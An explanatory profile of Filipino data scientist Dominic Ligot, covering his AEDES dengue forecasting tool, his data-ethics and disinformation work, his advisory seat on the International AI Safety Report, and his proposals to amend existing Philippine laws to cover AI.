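# Dominic "Doc" Ligot on data ethics and AI governance in the Philippines

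## Who is Dominic Ligot, and what has he done on data ethics and disinformation?

Dominic Vincent "Doc" Ligot is a Filipino data scientist. He founded CirroLytix, a data analytics company, and Data and AI Ethics PH, a non-profit that argues for responsible use of data and AI in the Philippines. He also represents the country on the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science on general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude).

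The Philippines has about 70 million registered voters, according to CSIS's *Midterm Outlooks* (2025). Two families dominate its national politics. Ferdinand Marcos Jr., son of the dictator whom a popular uprising removed in 1986, won the presidency in 2022. His vice president and rival, Sara Duterte, is the daughter of his predecessor, Rodrigo Duterte. Both camps campaign heavily on social media, which is one reason a data scientist there might work on disinformation.

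### Career and organisations

Ligot began in banking. MMA Global's undated biography, *Dominic Ligot*, lists two senior posts at the services arm of the Australian bank ANZ, one in risk analytics and one covering governance, regulation, fraud and surveillance. It also lists a regional data-science role at the database company Teradata and Uploan, a start-up he co-founded. Biographies from 2026, such as Global CIO Forum's *Dominic Vincent Ligot*, credit him with "nearly three decades" of experience.

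Ligot founded CirroLytix in 2017. In an August 2025 interview, *Doc Ligot on AI, Impact, and Why the Philippines Needs 1 Million AI Workers*, he says the idea came during a typhoon season, when his team was tracking reports on social media and he recognised "a cry for help" in them. By this account, the company had a social mission from the start. But according to an earlier profile on the website of the non-profit data.org, *Life-Saving Data for Public Health*, CirroLytix did ordinary corporate consulting until 2019, when its staff entered a hackathon (a contest to build working software in a day or two) because they wanted more meaningful work. Ligot also started the ethics group in 2019, at first as an online community called Data Ethics PH.

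Other people now lead both organisations. In March 2026, Data and AI Ethics PH's *About us* listed the writer and educator Carl Javier as the group's executive director, the data scientist Claire San Juan-Tayco as CEO of CirroLytix, and Ligot as founder. *Dominic Ligot*, his author page on the technology publishing site HackerNoon, still gave his title as "CEO and CTO" in April 2026, but the group's own staff list is probably more reliable.

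He also co-founded the Analytics Association of the Philippines, which has since added AI to its name. For the association, he led Project SPARTA, a national training programme that has taught data skills to more than 40,000 professionals, according to Data and AI Ethics PH. He has sat on the board of the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ), a non-profit newsroom. PyCon APAC's *Dominic Ligot* (2025), written for a programmers' conference that March, lists him as a trustee, but the 2026 biography from Global CIO Forum does not mention the seat, so he may have given it up. The 2026 biographies list a newer role, chair of the committee on AI ethics and safety at the Philippine AI Business Association. He has also been head of AI and research at IBPAP, the association of the country's outsourcing companies.

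### AEDES, a forecasting tool for dengue

CirroLytix's best-known project is AEDES, which stands for Advanced Early Detection and Exploration Service and is the name of the mosquito genus that carries dengue. The Philippines has the most dengue cases in its region. A 2026 study, *Spatiotemporal clusters and dengue hotspots in the Philippines*, cites an adjusted average of more than 800,000 cases a year, at a cost of about $345 million. In 2019 the government declared a national dengue epidemic.

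According to *Life-Saving Data for Public Health*, the official case counts Ligot's team found in 2019 were months out of date, too late to help. They were also in PDF files, and someone had to spend at least four hours typing them in. A 2018 study of Metro Manila, *Using Google Trends to Examine the Spatio-Temporal Incidence and Behavioral Patterns of Dengue Disease*, had already criticized the health department's surveillance system for slow reporting and publication.

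AEDES is meant to predict dengue outbreaks using weather and Google search data, which should show signs of an outbreak before the official count does. Rain and warmth let mosquitoes breed, infections follow, and people who feel ill or worried search for dengue before hospitals report the cases. The team's entry on the contest website, NASA Space Apps Challenge's *AEDES PROJECT* (2019), describes the first version. It combined monthly temperature and rainfall from local weather stations with Google's search index for four dengue-related terms, and it fitted separate models for the whole country and for four regions. The Metro Manila model, the simplest, estimates a month's cases from rainfall and temperature three months earlier, with adjustments for June and September.

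The team published three models for each area, and these are the first listed. R² is the share of the variation in cases that a model reproduces, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Area | Number of predictors | Uses Google searches? | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 6 | Yes | 0.56 |
| Metro Manila | 4 | No | 0.70 |
| Eastern Visayas | 6 | Yes | 0.57 |
| Western Visayas | 17 | Yes | 0.81 |
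| Muslim Mindanao | 15 | Yes | 0.76 |

These numbers are respectable, but they measure how well each model fits the data the team used to build it. A health official needs to know how well it predicts later months, and the entry reports no such test. This matters most for the Western Visayas model, which has 17 predictors, a lot for monthly data. In an ordinary regression, adding even a meaningless predictor never lowers R². The 0.70 for Metro Manila, from four predictors, may well be the more trustworthy result. Strikingly, none of the three Metro Manila models uses Google searches, the most novel part of the idea. Searches rise with alarm as well as illness, and news coverage can cause alarm without any new infections. Google's flu tracker, an earlier system of the same kind, badly overestimated flu in the winter of 2012–13.

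A second part of AEDES looks for places where mosquitoes might breed. It uses satellite images and two standard indices, one for vegetation and one for water:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

NDWI = (green − near-infrared) / (green + near-infrared)

Plants reflect near-infrared light strongly and water absorbs it, so a high NDWI suggests standing water. But the satellites' pixels are 10 to 30 metres across, too coarse to pick out the buckets, old tyres and flowerpots where the dengue mosquito often breeds. The map can suggest a neighbourhood worth inspecting, but it is unlikely to locate a specific breeding site.

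The 2019 entry also claimed that each day of earlier response could save 5 lives and prevent 1,130 cases. Those figures are the country's average daily dengue deaths and cases at the time (138 deaths and 34,000 cases a month). The claim would hold only if one day's notice prevented every dengue infection and death that day, which no public health measure does.

CirroLytix has since rebuilt the tool three times. The UNICEF Venture Fund, which backs start-ups, invested $112,469 and describes the changes in *Cirrolytix's Journey to Revolutionize Dengue Prediction with AEDES* (2024). The third version moved from monthly regional figures to weekly provincial ones, and the fourth automated data collection and predictions. CirroLytix's current documentation, *Advanced Early Detection and Exploration Service for Dengue*, describes additional inputs (population density, relative wealth and the location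 of buildings and water bodies) and a third model that scores each locality on hazard, vulnerability and lack of capacity to cope.

Medical students and paediatricians in the south of the country tried the tool. They liked the layout but had trouble using it on phones and in some browsers. Their trial tested the interface, not the forecasts. A study in Zamboanga City, supported by a grant from the Department of Science and Technology, was meant to find out whether early community action guided by AEDES reduces dengue, but it was still unfinished in June 2024. The same UNICEF Venture Fund account also describes staff departures, delays and difficulty finding paying customers. Without the Zamboanga results, there is no good evidence on whether AEDES has prevented any dengue.

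AEDES won "Best Use of Data" at the 2019 NASA International Space Apps Challenge, a 48-hour hackathon with more than 29,000 participants in 71 countries. It was one of six global winners from 36 finalists. The award goes to the entry that best makes space data accessible or puts them to a unique use, so the judges were rewarding a clever prototype and could not have known whether it forecast well.

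In May 2021 AEDES became a "digital public good". The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which UNICEF supports, gives this status to openly licensed software, data, content and AI systems that serve the UN's development goals and meet its standard on matters such as privacy and avoiding harm. Ligot has called it the recognition that moved him most. The status certifies openness and good practice, which has some value, but it does not certify accuracy or use. In the alliance's register entry, *Advanced Early Dengue Prediction and Exploration Service*, the self-reported field for organisations using the tool reads "N/A". According to the log, a reviewer passed AEDES on data privacy in March 2026 but failed it on protection from harassment, though the entry still showed the tool as verified.

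### What he means by data ethics

One of Ligot's slogans is "Social problems are data problems", and AEDES is a hopeful example of that idea. The ethics group deals with cases where data do harm. He said in the 2025 interview that he started the group because companies were adopting AI quickly and "no one was really talking about fairness, bias, consent, accountability". The aim was to guide innovation, not stop it.

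A data.org biography, *Dominic “Doc” Ligot*, lists the group's six concerns: privacy, security, discrimination by AI, liability, data ownership, and what it calls "data poverty". Privacy usually means people's control over who knows what about them, and security means protecting stored data against theft or loss. Discrimination by AI occurs when an automated system treats some group worse than others, for example because its training data included few of that group's members. Ownership concerns the rights people keep over their data once a company or agency holds it.

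Liability is the question of who answers for harm. At a business forum in Manila, Ligot gave the example of a crash involving a self-driving car for hire (Go, 2024, *Monday's AI*). Prosecutors struggled to say who was responsible: the driver, who was not controlling the car, the operator, the manufacturer or the algorithm.

Data poverty is the least familiar of the six. Ligot defines it as "when people can't access or use data that could change their lives", which includes both a slow internet connection and a dengue count that sits in a PDF for months. This makes his data ethics broader than a list of prohibitions, because withholding useful data can be wrong, just as leaking private data can.

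Ligot has repeatedly discussed data breaches. The topics of his HackerNoon articles include a Philippine data breach, the safety of government portals and the legality of accessing data. He has commented in most detail on the 2023 breach of PhilHealth, the state health insurer. Hackers using the Medusa ransomware copied files from its servers and demanded $300,000. PhilHealth refused, and in early October the hackers began releasing the files. The insurer later said the attack had compromised the data of 13 million to 20 million members, according to South China Morning Post's *Philippines’ cybersecurity failures exposed as hackers leak state secrets, people’s data*.

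Ligot, then executive director of the ethics group, told the newspaper that the files included images of identity cards and mobile phone numbers. He said an email address, a phone number and an ID are enough to commit identity theft. He pointed out that PhilHealth had not approved a request to renew its antivirus subscription, which "usually" does not cost much, and attributed the wider problem to a weak privacy culture. He also criticized hackers who break into government sites to expose their flaws, because the leaked details belong to ordinary citizens.

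Ligot's other four concerns apply less directly, and the connections drawn here are not his own. Liability is the easiest to connect. In 2016 hackers took the personal data of up to 55 million voters from the Commission on Elections, and nobody was ever punished, according to the South China Morning Post. On ownership, a PhilHealth member might reasonably want to look through the leaked files for their own records, but the National Privacy Commission, the country's data regulator, warned that downloading them could itself break the Data Privacy Act of 2012. The commission instead built a search page where members enter their 12-digit number to check whether the leak may have exposed them, as its *Important Notice Regarding PhilHealthLeak Search Tool* explains. People without internet access cannot use the page, which is an example of data poverty in Ligot's sense. Discrimination by AI played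 no known part in the breach, but it could arise if an employer or lender fed leaked health records into a screening system.

### Research and comment on disinformation

Ligot says in the 2025 interview that his teams have "built systems that flag fake news and map disinformation networks". Little published evidence supports this. One prototype, Project Troglodyte, won the Break the Fake hackathon in 2019, but a prize is weak evidence of how well a system works. The only substantial study that lists him as an author is about Covid-19.

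In *Infodemiology* (2021), Ligot, Brennan-Rieder and colleagues treated false claims about the pandemic as if they were a disease. In epidemiology, the reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects, and an outbreak grows while R is above 1. The researchers calculated how R changed over time for misinformation on social media. They also used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share, and drew networks of the communities the posts passed through.

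Ligot and colleagues found 42 topics. R ranged between 1 and 3 for misinformation in general and peaked between 4 and 5 for one topic. The network contained 385 groups with 804 connections. The largest group accounted for 1,643 shares and just over a million interactions in 12 months. They suggest that such results could identify likely "super-spreaders" and show where to act first.

The method seems useful for deciding which false claims to tackle this week, but the disease analogy has limits. A thousand people can post the same falsehood on one day because they all watched the same broadcast. A calculation that treats each post as an infection caught from earlier posts will then overstate how contagious the claim is. Shares and interactions also do not measure belief, and the method does not separate deliberate disinformation from honest error.

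The paper says its methods would also work for political disinformation, but Ligot does not appear to have published an election study that applies them. He comments on elections, but the evidence comes from others. For the 2022 election, Gerardo Eusebio's analysis in Rappler (2022) covered 256 claims that the news site had fact-checked between October 2021 and March 2022. They had drawn about 67 million interactions, more than 15 times the total for the 2019 campaign. Nearly all the claims about Leni Robredo, Marcos's main opponent, were hostile, while nearly all the false claims about Marcos flattered him. The fact-checking coalition Tsek.ph also found him the main beneficiary and her the main victim, as PCIJ (2022) reported. These tallies depend on what fact-checkers chose to check, so they are better evidence of whom the falsehoods favored than of how many there were.

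Before the 2025 midterm elections, Ligot predicted in GMA News' *AI, deepfakes to figure more in campaign for Eleksyon 2025* that AI and deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio of real people) would feature more in the campaign. But at the forum in October 2024, he complained that Filipinos were "obsessed" with bad news about scams and deepfakes. He said the bad news was true, but the obsession could leave the country behind while others adopted AI.

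Both remarks hold up fairly well. *AI fakery rises but cheapfakes still rule the race* (Gonzales and Chua, 2025) counted 35 distinct altered claims that Tsek.ph's partners identified between 11 February and 10 May 2025. Eleven probably involved deepfakes, which is a real rise, but about two thirds of the sample used cruder methods. *Chasing the Wind?* (Lanuza, Sanchez and Berizo, 2026), a later paper from the University of the Philippines, also describes the use of generative AI in the campaign as "nascent".

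The same paper raises a harder problem for Ligot's approach. In 2016, campaigns relied on influencers with very large followings, but by 2019 they had moved to small ones who were harder to trace. By 2022, much of the material was not strictly false. Marcos's sister Imee released comic sketches about a character named "Len-Len" that played on old smears against Robredo without quite repeating them. A fact-checker has little to rate in such a sketch, and a system that flags false posts would probably let it through. Lanuza and colleagues accept that counting posts and tracing networks shows the scale of an operation, but they object that it misses how people produce the material and why it persuades. They tried to learn this from six months of fieldwork online and in the provinces.

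It also leaves out who pays. Internews' *Political Economy of Covert Influence Operations in the 2022 Philippine Elections* (2023) set out to estimate what campaigns spent on covert influencers, based on assumed fees per post and monthly retainers. Influence Industry Project's *Influence Campaigns in the Philippines* cites an estimate of 1.5 billion pesos for that year's trade. Ligot has said that whether AI manipulates or defends the truth depends on "who's holding the reins". Lanuza and colleagues argue that the main clients of the disinformation trade in Philippine elections are politicians, who also write the laws against it.

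## What does he do on the International AI Safety Report, and what does he say the Global South adds?

Ligot has advised on the International AI Safety Report but is not one of its authors. DICT, the Philippine information and communications technology department, nominated him to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members comment on drafts. In his brief public remarks about the report, he mainly argues that AI policy carries the biases of the people who make it, so a narrow group is likely to make distorted policy.

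### Who writes the report and who advises

The report began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK government, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, run the secretariat.

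Bengio and a team of more than 30 people write the text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that outside specialists comment on early drafts first. The writers then send a combined draft to the panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to companies and civil society organisations, and use the comments they find appropriate. They have "full discretion" over the content, while the panel gives "technical feedback only". The report does not recommend specific policies, nor does the panel endorse any.

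A panel member can therefore point out errors, suggest studies or argue that a draft neglects a risk, but cannot insert a paragraph or veto a finding. Under the procedures, a member who still disagrees can ask for a note of dissent, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice (2024). Ireland's representative dissented from the interim report, objecting that its tone was "excessively negative", as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues recount in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024).

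Accounts differ on how much say the members had over these rules. According to the UK government (2025), the chair and the panel agreed on them. Pouget and colleagues write that the UK set them "unilaterally" and gave the chair full editorial control. In both accounts, the members advise the chair, who makes the decisions.

Members are also responsible for sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries. Ligot's best-documented comments on the report come from this work.

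### Ligot's seat on the panel

*Strengthening AI governance*, a DICT-linked article reprinted in the trade magazine SAMENA Trends (2025), names Ligot as the department's nominee. The first full edition of Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists him under the Philippines with his company, CirroLytix. He was one of 33 members: 30 from countries and one each from the EU, the OECD and the UN. Most of the others worked for governments, universities or research institutes. Only two others are listed with a company, Japan's nominee (Sony) and Mexico's (LobsterTel).

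His position after that is less certain. The UK government's list of members, *International AI Safety Report*, showed the Philippines as "Awaiting nomination" when it was updated on 4 July 2025. This does not prove that he left. Australia was listed the same way and later had a member, Liming Zhu, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). DICT may also have filled its seat later, with Ligot or someone else.

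Ligot's membership is certain for the 2025 report but unconfirmed for the 2026 one. The 2026 edition lists the Philippines among the nominating countries but refers readers to a website for the members' names. So do two shorter updates published between the editions, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *First Key Update* (2025) in October and *Second Key Update* (2025) in November. Global CIO Forum's biography still calls Ligot a member, but it uses a version of the report's old name, so the wording may date from the first edition.

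It is also hard to tell how much he changed in the 2025 report. According to the article in SAMENA Trends, the Philippines' contributions focused on labour market risks, the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries, and the use of AI to make fake content. The report has a section on each, but the article does not give his comments or any passage that changed because of them. Bengio's interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), already had a section on the global AI divide.

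Jocelle Batapa-Sigue, who was a DICT undersecretary when the report came out, makes a stronger claim in *AI governance with purpose* (2025). She writes that the report recognised Ligot as a contributor, "ensuring that Philippine perspectives on AI safety were included". His seat on the panel ensured that someone from the Philippines could comment, but not that the writers would agree.

### His argument about bias

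Ligot's fullest remarks are in a February 2025 DICT statement, which Jocelle Batapa-Sigue (2025) posted on her website. He said that anyone putting together an AI policy team should "seriously consider positionality". In social science, positionality means how a person's background and place in society affect what they notice and value. He warned that a team that ignores it may make policies that "reinforce existing inequalities rather than solving them".

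He did not spell out the steps in between, but his argument seems to be that policymakers know some lives better than others, which affects the harms they look for. If they all come from similar backgrounds, they will tend to miss the same things, with nobody to correct them. Their rules will suit people like themselves and work less well for everyone else. Since the people they overlook often have less money and power, the rules can widen existing gaps. So whoever picks the team should look for varied backgrounds as well as technical skill.

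Ligot gave no example in the statement, but the 2025 report contains one that fits his point. AI models often handle non-Western languages poorly because their training data contain too little of them. A team that tested a chatbot only in English might approve it without learning that it gives worse answers in Tagalog or Cebuano, a problem a Filipino colleague would probably think to check for.

The argument is sound, but it supports including people with different experience more than it supports having one nominee per country. Ligot's work at CirroLytix and IBPAP, the outsourcing association, gives him a good view of what automation could do to Philippine employers, but not the perspective of a call centre agent or of someone who labels data for a few dollars a day. His reasoning applies to him too, because outsourcing companies have a stake in how people describe the risk to outsourced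 work, and a government that nominates one expert has chosen one perspective among many.

He was talking about teams that write policy, whereas the report he was promoting reviews evidence. A review can also be biased, through the choice of which risks to study and which research to count. The 2025 report acknowledges that measures of the research gap often rely on top journals and conferences, all of which publish in English. But a biased review needs a different remedy from a biased law, and better data from poorer countries might help more than another adviser would.

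Policymakers and scientists have to work together, but Ligot said that policymakers prefer principles and guidelines, scientists prefer data and experiments, and "both camps do not always speak the same language". DICT's statement illustrates the problem by praising the department's AI framework for aligning closely with "the report's recommendations", though the International AI Safety Report states that it does not recommend specific policies. The wording is the department's, not Ligot's, but a panel member's job includes explaining the findings accurately at home.

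### What he says about severe risks

The 2025 report sorts risks into three groups. Malicious use covers scams, fake content, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable answers, bias and loss of human control over AI systems. Systemic risks come from wide use of AI and include lost jobs and dependence on a few companies.

DICT and the Philippine Star were summarising the report when they described these risks, so their accounts don't show that Ligot holds views on all of them. DICT's statement mentions bioweapons and loss of control a few paragraphs before it quotes him. Icamina's *AI risks include child porn, existential threats*, a Philippine Star article from the same month, names him as a member of the panel but does not quote him.

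Ligot himself has stressed nearer and more familiar harms. He talked about bias and inequality in the DICT statement, and has commented elsewhere on disinformation, data breaches and jobs. In February 2026 he warned that without safer AI the country would get "shadow AI", which he described as "unregulated experimentation that exposes our citizens to risk", according to Manila Bulletin's *A roadmap to transform the country from fast AI adopters to sovereign* (2026). The term usually refers to employees using AI tools without their employer's approval. Ligot seems to use it more broadly, but still to mean careless use and weak oversight rather than AI that escapes control.

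He does not appear to have taken a public position on loss of control, AI-assisted biological weapons or human extinction. His silence is not evidence that he dismisses these risks, since a panel member has no duty to comment on every chapter and a Filipino audience may well have asked him about scams and jobs instead. Neither people who fear an AI catastrophe nor people who think the fear is overblown can cite him in support, even though he sits on the panel.

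### Does wider membership change the content?

The 2025 report covered poorer countries at length, including a section on what it calls the "AI R&D divide", the gap between countries in AI research and development. American developers made 56% of the notable general-purpose models of 2023. The main cause of the gap is the cost of computing power. A top AI chip cost $20,000 to $30,000 in November 2024, and training a leading model typically takes thousands or tens of thousands of them. Researchers who cannot afford this tend to build on foreign models, and their work inherits those models' weaknesses in local languages.

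The same section describes "ghost work", the mostly hidden and often precarious labour of people who prepare data for AI companies. The chapter on jobs adds a risk that matters greatly to the Philippines. Companies in rich countries may find it cheaper to automate work at home than to send it abroad, and one cited study suggests that countries with many workers in outsourced services such as customer support may be the most exposed. Bengio and his co-writers also found no evidence that training programmes help poorer countries produce significant AI models.

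Bengio and colleagues dropped much of this from the second edition in 2026, when they narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable AI. They kept the chapters on jobs and AI-generated content, two of the three areas that the Philippines had reportedly focused on. They cut the section on the third, the research divide, and the one on bias, which Ligot himself had warned about. They also cut the sections on privacy, the environment and copyright.

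The report's 2026 edition still covers poorer countries. It notes that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), published by Singapore's digital minister, records a public discussion that month in which Lee Tiedrich, a senior adviser to the report, said the report also raised the need to adapt safety tests to different cultures and norms. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data, though this is a politician's contribution rather than a finding of the report.

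The panel hardly changed, so it can't explain the narrower scope. The 2026 edition lists 29 of the same 30 countries, all but the United States. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda took part both times. Bengio writes that the narrower scope followed "extensive consultation" and was meant to complement other efforts, including the UN's. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it also suggests that the decision about scope matters far more than the nationality of those who comment on the draft.

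Who writes the report may matter more as well. Chinasa Okolo, a researcher who studies AI in poorer countries, was in the writing group for the 2025 report but not the 2026 one. Her absence is only weak evidence, because the reports do not credit individual sections and the narrower scope may have left less for her to do. But in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), Okolo and Raji have since argued more generally that inclusion should give poorer countries a significant role in starting governance efforts, rather than invite them to the sidelines of meetings or ask them to sign agreements that others have drafted. By that standard, a seat on a panel that reviews a nearly finished draft is a modest gain.

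The opposing worry is that government nominees bring politics into science. Pouget and colleagues accept that involving policymakers makes them more likely to trust the findings, but warn that it also slows the work and can dilute it. Their main comparison is the UN's climate panel, where representatives of 195 governments approve the summary line by line and a full cycle takes five to seven years. Some critics say the panel makes its forecasts too optimistic for the sake of compromise. But Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, warns that if scientists cut themselves off from governments entirely, policymakers may find their work irrelevant.

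The AI report is fairly safe from political dilution because government nominees can't block a sentence. Ireland's complaint about tone, for example, was only recorded as a dissent. But nominees' lack of a veto also limits what Ligot could do for the Global South. Pouget and colleagues would prefer two reports, a quick one by independent scientists on advanced AI and a slower, broader one that UN member states help to shape.

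The UN has since set up its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which Bengio co-chairs with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa and whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Its preliminary report of July 2026 treats dependency and the concentration of AI in a few hands as central challenges, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*. A critic in Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* finds the harms that Ressa's work details "effectively absent" from the report. If the critic is right, even co-chairing the panel does not guarantee that a person's experience will be included in its report.

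## How does he think the Philippines should regulate and build AI?

Ligot thinks Congress should update four existing laws to cover AI instead of passing a separate AI law. He also wants the country to build its own AI so that Filipinos are not merely customers of foreign systems.

### His case against a general AI law

In *Stop Writing New AI Laws. Amend the Old Ones* (2025), a December column for the website Financial Adviser, Ligot calls AI a "powerful amplifier of issues we already face". He sees deepfakes, AI-written phishing messages and automated hacking as new ways to commit fraud, identity theft and unauthorized access. If he is right, the laws against those crimes already apply and only need updating.

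Philippine practice mostly supports him. The lawyer Edsel Tupaz finds in *Philippines AI Note* (2026), his survey of the law as of April 2026, that the authorities treat AI as a tool for committing ordinary offences. For example, when a deepfake video showed President Marcos giving a military order, the complaints relied on existing penal provisions on unlawful publications. But the case was still under investigation, and the courts have not yet settled how such provisions apply to AI-made content.

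Ligot also argues that broad new laws overlap with old ones and leave gaps between them. He says that in the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012, Congress tried to cover every online offence at once and produced overlaps, ambiguities and a crime of online libel that people have used against journalists and critics. He expects an "AI Act" to cause similar problems, with several statutes covering the same conduct and offenders escaping punishment where the statutes don't match.

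At least one bill gives him reason to worry. It would impose a fine of at least 1 million pesos for using AI to create or spread disinformation, according to the Inquirer article *Bill that seeks to regulate use of artificial intelligence filed in Senate*. Officials could use such a vaguely defined crime against critics, much as they did with online libel.

But the 2012 example shows the danger of drafting a crime badly more than the danger of passing a new law. Congress could have added the same libel clause by amending an existing law. The Data Privacy Act, which Ligot considers a sound framework, was also a broad new law from 2012, and it created a new agency, the National Privacy Commission.

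His last premise is that existing agencies can enforce the law. He argues that if Congress states plainly that a law covers AI, investigators will not have to ask whether they have jurisdiction, and the country will not need another bureaucracy. He is also concerned about cost. In an earlier column, *The Philippines at an AI Crossroads* (2025), he warned that strict rules could slow adoption, especially by start-ups and small firms, though he accepted that thoughtful regulation might reassure investors.

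Amending existing laws is not obviously easier than passing a new one. Ligot's plan could take four separate bills, whereas a single AI act could amend all four laws at once. Another Inquirer piece, *Shouldn’t we already have AI laws?*, notes that all the AI bills in the previous Congress died. So the choice between new laws and amendments probably matters less than what the rules require and who enforces them.

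### The four laws he would amend

| Law | What Ligot would add |
|---|---|
| Data Privacy Act | A definition of automated decision-making, a right to an explanation, and human intervention in high-stakes cases such as credit scoring and job applications |
| Cybercrime Prevention Act | Explicit coverage of AI-generated content and malicious autonomous systems |
| Intellectual Property Code | Rules on who owns AI-assisted works, who counts as author or inventor, and partial protection for works made largely by machines |
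| Labor Code | Openness about AI in workforce decisions, human review of hiring and firing, retraining by employers who automate jobs, and limits on surveillance |

The cybercrime amendment is the riskiest of these. Ligot would widen a law he himself cites as a warning, and he does not propose to narrow its libel provisions first. If the whole act applied to "AI-generated content", its online libel provisions would too, and a satirist who used an image generator might be prosecuted.

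Ligot has found a real gap in intellectual property law. Tupaz explains that only people and legal entities can be authors under Philippine law, which leaves it unclear whether the developer, the user or nobody owns a work made mostly by a machine. But Ligot's list omits whether AI companies may train their models on other people's work without permission, which is odd because data ownership is one of the six concerns of his own ethics group. In *AI has transformed from an interesting tech toy*, Emerson Bañez, a law professor at the University of the Philippines, objects that technology companies take data with "neither meaningful consent nor compensation", and doubts that traditional contract and intellectual property law can deal with it.

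The labor amendments would change less than they seem to, apart from the duty to retrain. Employers already need a lawful cause and a fair procedure to dismiss someone, whether or not software recommended it. The National Privacy Commission also said in a 2024 opinion that AI may score call centre agents' calls if the purpose is specific, the processing is necessary and the agents' rights do not outweigh it. A duty to retrain would be new and possibly expensive, but Ligot does not say how much training employers would have to provide or for how long.

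### How a refused loan would go

Suppose a lending app in Manila rejects a woman's application without human review. The app's model, built by a developer in Shanghai, wrongly counted a gap in her income records as a missed payment.

She already has some protection. According to Tupaz, a 2022 circular from the National Privacy Commission requires the lender to register the system and record its lawful basis for using the data, the system's methods and logic, and the decisions that may follow. The lender must also give notification when a decision that significantly affects someone is based solely on an automated process. Ligot fairly calls the commission's AI advisories "soft guidance", but this circular is binding.

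These duties mainly concern how the system works in general, and do not clearly entitle the woman to learn why it refused her or to have a person reconsider the decision. If she thinks the lender broke the privacy law, she can complain to the commission. The lender may face a fine even if the fault lies in the Shanghai company's software. To win damages in court, she would have to prove that somebody's negligence caused her loss, which is difficult when nobody can see how the model reached its score.

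Ligot's amendments would require the lender to give her an explanation and involve a human. She could point out the mistake, and an employee could correct it. This would be an improvement, provided the employee does more than approve the model's recommendations.

It would do less about a model that scores everyone from poor districts too low, because each applicant would see only their own refusal, and each explanation might look reasonable. Finding the pattern requires testing the model on thousands of applications, and Ligot's privacy amendments do not mention such audits.

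The example of the Shanghai developer is based on a similar case in Ferrer and Tupaz's *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines* (2026). They would base a company's duties on what it does. A lender would have to disclose when it scores a borrower, submit to audits if it supplies its model to a bank, and explain why if it refuses credit. The central bank would oversee these duties in lending, and the labor department would oversee those for AI that manages workers. Like Ligot's plan, theirs relies on existing agencies, but it also addresses the gap in his.

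### The case for a general law

The Commission on Human Rights, a state body, supports an approach that Ligot opposes. Its *Position Paper on House Bills* recommends a single "mother bill" that would consolidate AI legislation, require human rights assessments in advance, register AI systems and set up an independent oversight body.

One reason to want this is that a single AI system can fall under several agencies. The same model might screen job applicants, score borrowers and answer patients' questions, and each of three regulators would see only one of those uses. Fulcrum's *Philippine AI governance* warns that leaving each agency to write its own rules, without a law or executive action behind them, could produce overlapping mandates, a fault Ligot also finds in new laws.

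His partial answer is that another statute would add another overlap, while an amendment would clarify what each agency is responsible for. Some institutions have also regulated AI without a general law. The Supreme Court's AI rules and the education department's order on AI both sort uses by risk, as the EU's AI Act does, but they cover only courts and schools.

Both sides are weak on enforcement. An independent body could employ people who know how to test a model, which few agencies can do now, but the bills in Congress mostly fall short of creating one. Ferrer and Tupaz say the council that several of the bills would create could only give advice. In *From principles to practice* (2026), they call two House bills for an AI "bill of rights" "rich in rights but poor in mechanisms". Ligot's amendments could fail in the same way. The Data Privacy Act, for instance, led to no punishment for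 the 2016 theft of voters' records.

Ligot's position is weakest on general-purpose AI. The laws he would amend apply when someone mishandles data, commits a crime, claims rights to a work or manages an employee. None of his amendments would require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to report a serious accident afterwards. Tupaz finds no settled answer on who is liable if a system causes harm through behaviour that emerged after the company deployed it.

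A Philippine law might not achieve much here either, because the leading developers are abroad and the country may be unable to enforce rules against them. It could still bind local companies that use their models. Ligot does not appear to have answered this objection, though he sat on the advisory panel of a report about these systems.

### Building AI at home

Ligot worries at least as much about the country doing too little with AI. At the October 2024 forum where he called Filipinos "obsessed" with scams and deepfakes, he complained that "we don't have incentives to do AI", as Go reported. He noted that Malaysia was training 30,000 engineers, and said the Philippine science department's budget was less than 0.2% of GDP, when 1% would be ideal. Joey Salceda, a congressman at the forum, replied that grants were available but admitted that bureaucracy got in the way.

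By February 2026 Ligot was summing up the problem with the slogan "We are fast adopters but slow builders." He proposes sovereign AI, which a country develops and controls to meet its own needs. He and Carl Javier of the ethics group had already written the essay "The Case for Sovereign AI" (2025) for *The Solutions Review*, the yearly journal of the Philippine office of Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

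The foundation also supported a forum on 2 February 2026 that Ligot's company and the ethics group organised. Officials, members of Congress, business associations and civil society groups discussed a national roadmap, based on CirroLytix's *Grassroots Perspectives on AI*. As Manila Bulletin reported, the plan has four parts:

- **Education:** AI training for parents and teachers as well as students.
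- **Engineering:** investment in five layers, from electricity and control of data up to algorithms, governance and effects on society.
- **Enforcement:** executive orders, national technical standards and codes of ethics for each sector, with no "mega law".
- **Ethics:** practical ways for citizens to seek redress when AI harms them.

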